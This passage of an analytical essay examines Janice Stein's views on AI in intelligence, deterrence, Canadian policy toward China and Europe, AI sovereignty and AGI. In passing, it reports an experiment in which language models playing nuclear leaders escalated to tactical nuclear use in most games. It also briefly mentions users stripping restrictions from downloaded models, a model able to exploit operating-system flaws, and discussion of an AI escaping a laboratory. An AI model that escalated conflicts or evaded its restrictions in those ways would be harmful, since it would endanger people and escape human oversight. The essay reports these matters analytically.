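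She also said that democracies have a "huge advantage" in applying new technology because they allow open discussion, which exposes problems. That is plausible for equipment, since soldiers who can complain about a bad drone are more likely to get a better one, but less convincing for intelligence. Israel in 1973 was a democracy with a combative press, but a small group of officials working in secret held the assumption that misled it.

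Both panellists stressed the value of publishing intelligence, which let outsiders follow force movements and casualties and strengthened international condemnation of Russia. But publishing it before the invasion did not deter Vladimir Putin, who went ahead after learning that Washington knew his plans. This is roughly what Stein's theory predicts for a leader who found the status quo unacceptable or badly misjudged his chances.

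The university's report says that AI "may be absent from Ukrainian battlegrounds", but does not attribute the remark to Stein. The claim was doubtful even then, because Reuters had reported in March 2022 that Ukraine's defence ministry was using facial recognition from the American company Clearview AI. Georgia Tech's *Lindsay Participates in Panel on Myths of Technology, Realities of War* (2022) lists AI's role in Ukraine among the topics the panel discussed.

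It is plainly wrong now. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The kits let a drone keep following its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) point to the software that recommended targets to Israeli forces in Gaza, and to agreements in late 2024 by which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made their models available for American defence work.

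### *Elements of Deterrence*

In *Elements of Deterrence*, a later book, Lindsay and the political scientist Erik Gartzke examine how new technology affects deterrence. They start from the fact that the classical theory grew out of Cold War nuclear threats and that strategists have since stretched it to cover cyberspace and much else.

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, explains their answer in a summary of the book. What people call deterrence is a set of policies, including coercion, defence, accommodation and deception, that interfere with each other. A public show of force may help to coerce an opponent, but it reveals what deception would have hidden. Technologies also differ in which policies they suit. For example, a state that reveals a way into an enemy's computer network to frighten the enemy will probably lose that access, because the enemy can now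 close it. This is much less of a problem with missiles.

Stein contributed a 2025 review of *Elements of Deterrence* to a symposium published for the American Political Science Association. She had already endorsed the book on its Oxford University Press page, calling the analysis brilliant and singling out its finding that "integrated deterrence", the idea of combining every instrument of power into one deterrent, is impossible "because all good things do not go together". Endorsements are meant to sell books, so this one is evidence of what she admires in the argument, but not of where she disagrees with it.

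Stein admires the book for arguing, as she reads it, that a government cannot choose the right mix of instruments until it knows what political result it wants. She made the same demand of hospitals in *The Cult of Efficiency*. The argument also applies to military AI. A government with a faster targeting system or a better forecast must still decide whether it wants to frighten an opponent, reassure it or mislead it.

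### When AI advises leaders

Stein's 2022 lecture was about AI that helps analysts, and she does not appear to have applied her theory of deterrence to AI that advises leaders in a crisis. Others have taken up the question. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable, says that new technologies threaten stability partly by affecting the psychology of decision-makers, which undermines the presumption that they are rational.

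Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could contribute to a decision to go to war. Automated defences might start a conflict without anyone deciding to, for instance if underwater drones from two navies reacted to each other. Software might also advise the people who decide, which has already begun on a small scale. Contractors working with American special forces tested a system for predicting Taliban attacks. Erskine and Miller worry less about machines escaping control than about leaders who treat a fluent answer as a considered judgment and hand over responsibility for it.

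Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cites an experiment in which people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid had failed to flag and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely reliable indicators.

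That could be disastrous in a nuclear crisis. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it had malfunctioned. A future officer with a more impressive system might not doubt it, even though developers would have had to train it on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones.

Horowitz expects the danger to depend on how sure a state is of its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that trusts its submarines to survive has little reason to hand any part of the decision to a machine, while a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first hour has more reason to accept an unreliable system because it is fast. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted than the United States, and he interprets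 Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons the same way.

He also gives reasons for optimism. Militaries want their weapons to work, and leaders dislike losing control of them. Faster detection of a launch could give a leader more time to think. Trust in a technology tends to start too high, fall too low and only later match its performance, so he expects the greatest danger early on. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test any of this.

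His argument resembles Stein's. Like the leader who values the status quo at −30, a state that fears for its arsenal accepts a gamble that a more secure party would refuse. If so, an opponent that uses AI to track the state's submarines or mobile missiles, hoping to strengthen its own position, may push the state towards the most dangerous uses of AI.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, provides some experimental evidence of how AI models themselves behave. Payne had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

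That last result is close to what Stein and her colleagues said about people, but it cannot confirm their explanation. A language model has no office to lose or country to fear for, and it may just be reproducing the kind of crisis that people write about. Payne's models also played the leaders, whereas for now a model is more likely to advise one. Newer models, which may behave differently, have replaced all three. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that a machine will be calmer than a frightened leader.

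Whether better advice would help depends on why leaders go wrong. In her lecture for the Canada School of Public Service, Stein said of Kabul that "predictions drove decisions as they almost always do." Her work on deterrence describes cases of the reverse, in which what leaders needed to do shaped what they predicted. In the lecture, she noted that Canadian analysts, whose country had no troops in Afghanistan, had less motive than the Americans to be optimistic. They were surprised anyway, which suggests that wishful thinking was not the only problem.

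An accurate AI could correct the leader who thinks his chance of winning is 60 percent when it is 30, provided he believes it and does not keep rephrasing the question until he gets the answer he wants. The value he puts on attacking would then fall from +36 to −12. That prevents a war if he values the status quo at 0, but if he values it at −30, he still attacks, knowing more accurately how likely he is to lose.

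## China, international rules and the public debate on AI risk

In the panel after Stein's 2022 lecture, Martin Green raised complaints that China steals Western technology. Stein replied that the regulations Canada had passed in response would probably "prove to be one of our biggest own goals", according to the Canada School of Public Service's transcript. Some of the officials listening were probably carrying out those regulations, and she knew of almost nobody in the Canadian government who agreed with her.

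### Research ties with China

Stein said the regulations were based on the idea that China lags and sends students and professors to Western laboratories, where they can learn ideas and take them home without copying any files. She argued that keeping them out might have worked twenty years earlier, but that China had since taken the lead in some important fields, so Canada should send its own professors and graduate students to the best Chinese universities to catch up. She said some of these fields were in AI but did not name them.

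Green agreed that more Canadians should study in China, recalling that about five years earlier some 150,000 Chinese students were in Canada and perhaps 1,500 Canadians were studying in China. He put off discussing the rest, saying that "there are a lot of things going on" and that Canada had put some safeguards in place.

The security case that Green left unstated holds whether or not China is behind in the field, since any army can use a better method of steering drones. Chinese law obliges citizens and organizations to assist state intelligence work, and the government has a policy of applying civilian research to weapons. Stein's proposal also carries a risk for the people she would send. China held two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, for nearly three years, until September 2021.

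Canada has tightened its rules since the panel. Under the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, in force since May 2024, federal agencies refuse grants for work on listed technologies if any researcher involved has ties to one of about a hundred listed institutions, most of them Chinese. The listed technologies include AI and quantum technology. The policy covers only federal grants, so it is narrower than the "visceral reflex" to keep people out that Stein criticized, but it applies to fields in which Canada may have the most to learn. Canadians lose little if most of China's best work comes from companies and universities that are not listed.

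Stein discussed China again in a 2026 interview with Jonathan Hausman of the pension fund Ontario Teachers', recorded as she prepared to step down as director of the Munk School. The transcript, Ontario Teachers' *Thoughts on a changing global order from Janice Stein*, is the fullest record of her views on AI since ChatGPT's release. She said that war between China and the United States would be so catastrophic that it is "off the table", and that the two countries now compete over technology. She did not repeat her call to send students.

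That claim is surprisingly confident for a scholar of misperception. Egypt could not have won an all-out war in 1973 either, but Anwar Sadat planned a smaller one.

Stein expects most of the world to build on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheaper. She said many North American companies were already choosing them and called this "a big win for China". She is right that the best open models are Chinese, but her account of their origin is doubtful. She said Chinese companies buy models from OpenAI and Anthropic, adapt them and release the results. Neither company sells the files of its leading models, and both refuse to serve China. American developers do accuse Chinese rivals of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, but Chinese laboratories also train large models of their own.

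If China leads in open models, that supports Stein's view that Canadians have something to learn there. It also makes travelling to China less necessary, because a graduate student in Toronto can download a model and read the paper published with it.

### Europe's rules and the divided internet

In 2022 Stein was interested in how Europe could set rules for an industry in which it hardly competed. By her count, only two of the top twenty technology companies were European, Nokia and Ericsson, and both were near the bottom. The rest were Chinese or American. Yet Facebook and Google complied with European data standards, she thought because one standard is more efficient for a company that treats the world as one market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect.

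Jon Lindsay had just given the officials the example of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. He said the agency would have to review Europeans' complaints about surveillance so that Facebook and Google could stay in business in Europe.

To see how the effect works and how it could fail, suppose a company earns 100 a year, 25 of it in Europe. Following European rules everywhere costs it 5, and building a separate European version costs 8, so it follows them everywhere. If the internet then splits into regions behind firewalls, the company has to build regional versions anyway, and a separate European version adds only 2 to its costs. It now follows European rules only in Europe. If its European earnings fell below 2, it would leave the European market.

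Stein asked whether the single internet was nearly at an end and whether Europe would lose some of its leverage in a smaller one, though she called this speculation. Companies sometimes treat Europe separately even without new firewalls. Meta, for example, launched its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 but kept it out of the European Union until December.

By 2026 Stein was much more critical of Europe. At the Munk School's event on AI sovereignty that March, she called European AI regulation "an absolute disaster" that "went too far", and said Canada could not risk the same mistake because its innovation ecosystem is more fragile (Lowey, 2026, *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*). These remarks do not contradict her earlier view, because bad rules can still spread widely.

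Lowey quotes no evidence from Stein for the verdict, and the timing makes it hard to support. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and those duties had not yet taken effect when she spoke. Europe's shortage of large technology companies, which she had described in 2022, is older than the Act. A better argument for her view would be that companies hold back when they expect a law, and that the fixed cost of complying is trivial for Google but may put a company of ten people out of business.

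The EU has since moved some way towards her position. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The delay does not confirm her prediction about a divided internet, because she was explaining why foreign companies obey European rules, and here European lawmakers delayed the rules themselves.

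Canada's position is very different from Europe's. Its AI bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Jaxson Khan, another speaker at the March event, pointed out that its data laws are 25 years old, which he called a vulnerability. Stein's warning is about a mistake Canada might make later rather than this existing gap.

### Surveillance, disinformation and democracy

Green had also asked whether free societies could keep up with governments that collect far more data about their citizens. Stein thought the advantage was exaggerated. Early computers ran on punched cards, and operators checked the cards because they knew some contained errors. She expected AI to develop the same way, with more investment in good data and less in gathering everything. Mass surveillance was "really wasteful and expensive", she said, and did not give the results people wanted.

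She supported this with a project from the AI company DeepMind, which she said had scraped the whole web and produced garbage. The example soon became less convincing, because a few months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose underlying model had also learned from enormous amounts of web text. Still, OpenAI had filtered the text and then paid people to rate the model's answers, so Stein was right that quality control would matter.

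Surveillance can also serve a dictatorship even if it predicts poorly. People who believe that someone is reading their messages will censor themselves, even if nobody is. In her lecture, Stein had also said that analyzing who contacts whom reveals so much that democracies restrict it. She was probably objecting to indiscriminate collection, since she told Green that he needed to define more precisely what he wanted to do.

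In the Ontario Teachers' interview, Stein called China's surveillance state the most sophisticated in the world, but thought open models might undermine it. Somebody at home with a model on a phone "can go anywhere", she said, and this frightens a Chinese elite that cares above all about the regime's survival. Users can often remove a model's restrictions once they have its files. But the censors have the same models, and can use them to read far more messages than before.

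The idea that AI favours open societies also came up on *Friday Focus*, her weekly podcast with Rudyard Griffiths, when ChatGPT first appeared. In the episode notes, Munk Debates credits both hosts with explaining why ChatGPT was "a very big deal" and why it might give open societies a new advantage over authoritarian ones. This is one of the few opinions on AI in the programme's notes that can safely be attributed to her, and it is consistent with what she had said about democracies and military technology that spring.

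There is very little material on disinformation, and Stein appears to have left no clear statement of her own on the subject. A January 2026 episode from Munk Debates, *Trump’s Davos TACO, Carney’s vision for Canada*, discussed an AI-generated video in which a fake John Bolton, the former American ambassador to the UN, talked about the Canadian prime minister's visit to China. It had more than 180,000 views. The notes include a worry about how easily foreign governments could use such videos, but do not attribute it to either host.

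She has been more explicit about inequality. In the interview she said that democracy as we know it is only 75 to 100 years old and has always depended on a growing middle class. She now sees some people and institutions driving change while a much larger group does not, and she said this will increase inequality and make democracy harder to sustain. The cheap Chinese models she has also discussed could partly offset this, because they make it easier for the larger group to catch up.

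### Canada's dependence and its AI strategy

Stein said in the press release for *Sovereign by Design* that she no longer expects international rules to protect Canada. Khan and the economist Sean Mullin wrote the report, which the Munk School (2026) published in March. Stein is listed on the team of the school's *AI Competitiveness Project*, which produced it. Both Stein and the report define sovereignty over AI as freedom from coercion.

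She explained it to Hausman with a hypothetical case. Canadian data sit on a server in Canada that belongs to an American cloud company. A U.S. president declares an emergency and forbids the company to update the server. The data are still in Canada, but Canada can no longer rely on the server. So the location of the data matters less than who can give orders to the company. She said only the United States and China can afford to build everything themselves, so Canada should share a cloud with countries unlikely to coerce it, such as Germany and South Korea.

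This would remove one means of pressure but leave another, because a cloud that Canada shared with Germany and South Korea would still need the most advanced chips. Khan said at the March event that almost all designs for those chips come from one American company, Nvidia. Stein raised the more immediate obstacle that Canada would have to change how its government buys technology to favour domestic companies, and its trade obligations limit how far it can do that. She also said that too few people in government understand the technology.

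Chinese open models do surprisingly well on Stein's test, because Beijing cannot switch off a model that a Canadian company has already downloaded, whereas Washington could cut off an American cloud service. A downloaded model might contain hidden flaws, though, and its developer might keep the next version closed. Stein does not seem to have discussed these points.

The federal government's promises include 850 megawatts of computing capacity through partnerships by 2030, a public supercomputer by 2031 and $700 million to make computing affordable for smaller companies, according to RBC, a Canadian bank. Lowey (2026) reports in *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* that experts at an Ottawa webinar in August 2026 said the $2.3 billion strategy was too small to make much difference to Canadian-owned infrastructure.

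*Friday Focus* had already discussed the strategy in Munk Debates' *America’s security guarantee is tested, while Canada’s AI strategy comes up short*. The notes are scathing but do not separate the two hosts' views. They call talk of sovereign AI meaningless without a plan to compete with American technology giants, and criticize Ottawa for neglecting tax reform and competition policy. Stein also worries about dependence on American companies, but speaking to Hausman she praised the prime minister as someone "who gets the disruption" and said that some of the necessary reform was under way, so the harsher tone may be Griffiths's.

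### AGI and the Munk Debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2022 Stein considered it a matter for science fiction and conversations around the coffee machine, "way, way, way out at the end of the frontier". She said that a machine would have to learn on its own to replace people, and that after 2,000 years neither philosophers nor scientists agreed on what learning is. She expected AI to help people do their work.

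She told the officials about her new espresso machine, which offered twelve drinks. Within three days it had removed all but the one she wanted from its display. She asked whether it was thinking or just recognizing a pattern, and said it was still an open question whether such machines could learn.

An engineer would say that the espresso machine had learned, in the limited sense that its behaviour improved with data. Philosophers may want more than that, but employers and generals don't have to wait for them to agree. If a machine can do an analyst's job as well as she can, it can replace her whether or not anyone calls that learning. The lack of a definition was therefore a poor reason to think AGI was far off.

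The question became public within a year. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The notes for Munk Debates' *AI Anxiety* (2023), an episode from 31 March, include the question of how likely people are to create a machine that "slips its digital handcuffs", but not Stein's answer. In May the hosts previewed a public debate on AI in another episode, Munk Debates' *Debating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

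That debate took place at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI from the Montreal institute Mila, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Stein was not a debater.

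Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the resolution and 33 percent disagreed. Afterwards, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent had changed their opinions, which would make the final vote 64 to 36. The technology blog Global Nerdy put the opponents' gain at 4 percent. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The 3 percent is a net figure, so more people may have changed their minds, with some moving in each direction.

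Stein and Griffiths discussed the debate on *Friday Focus* the next day. In its notes, Munk Debates asks which arguments most affected the audience but does not record which ones persuaded Stein.

### Office work, Mythos and the banks

Later episodes dealt with more immediate problems. Munk Debates' *Trump gives Hamas an ultimatum* was partly about "AI slop", substandard material produced quickly with AI, and its effects on universities and workplaces. In February 2026 the hosts discussed a trillion-dollar fall in the value of software shares that followed the release of AI tools for legal and financial work. The notes for that episode, Munk Debates' *Trump needs to make a decision on Iran*, include a warning that AI is coming for white-collar jobs "in a way that we can’t even imagine". They attribute an opinion about Iran to Stein, but not this warning.

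*Iran’s window of maximum leverage and a new AI model*, a spring episode from Munk Debates, was about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in major operating systems. According to the episode notes, a "laissez faire attitude" towards AI is to blame and a "Y2K moment" is coming. The term refers to the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. The comparison is imperfect, since programmers in 1999 knew both the flaw and the deadline. It is unclear from the notes whether the remark about laissez-faire was made by Stein, who had said only weeks earlier that Europe regulated too much.

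In the Ontario Teachers' interview, Stein said that Anthropic had decided its Mythos model was too frightening to release and had shared it first with American institutions. In her view, this left institutions in Canada, Britain and France "living in the dark" about threats they had to deal with. She recommended heavy spending on cybersecurity, with the strongest protection for national security data, and expected defenders to use AI against AI. She also said a foreign actor had hacked her phone two weeks before the interview.

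Stein also raised the possibility that AI could disrupt financial institutions so badly that the crisis of 2007–2009 would look like "a momentary hiccup". She would not put a probability on it, but wanted teams to tell stories of how it could happen, with some members attacking and others defending, an approach similar to her advice on Kabul. A bank can use such stories to find its weaknesses, but to choose between ten precautions it still needs some idea of which disaster is most likely.

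No *Friday Focus* episode on AI seems to have followed between June and the summer break. The July 2026 episode about an AI model escaping from a laboratory is from a different Munk Debates programme, with the columnist Andrew Coyne.

Stein's view of the danger from AI has changed since 2022, mostly because she now sees the technology differently. In 2022 she expected AI mainly to assist people. She now says that we are beginning to automate cognition, at a pace she cannot find words to describe. She told Hausman that this had never happened before, which is too strong, since calculators automated arithmetic long ago. She also called the present a time of "maximum risk", by which she meant that the possible outcomes vary widely, from serious threats to cybersecurity to medicine that lets people live to 120.

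The dangers she describes are hacked banks, weakened democracies and countries that others can coerce. When she said that AI models were "breaking out", she meant that users were getting past restrictions, not that machines were escaping human control. It is still unknown whether she thinks AI could threaten human existence. She also has not said publicly whether she still considers AGI distant, a view that would be hard to reconcile with what she now says about the pace of AI development.
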